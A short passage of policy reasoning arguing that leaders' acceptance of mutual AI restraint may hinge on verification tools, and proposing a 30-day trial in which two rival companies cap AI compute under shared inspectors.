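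Leaders' willingness to restrain AI can also depend on the tools available. If Drexler is right, they may reject mutual restraint because they think it is impossible, and inspections that work could change what they want. A small trial would help show whether this is happening. Two rival companies could limit the computing power they use for AI research for 30 days and have the same inspectors check both, using AI to search the records. If the inspectors couldn't tell whether the companies had kept to the limit, better tools would be the priority. If they could tell, but neither company would agree to a longer limit, better tools would probably make little difference.
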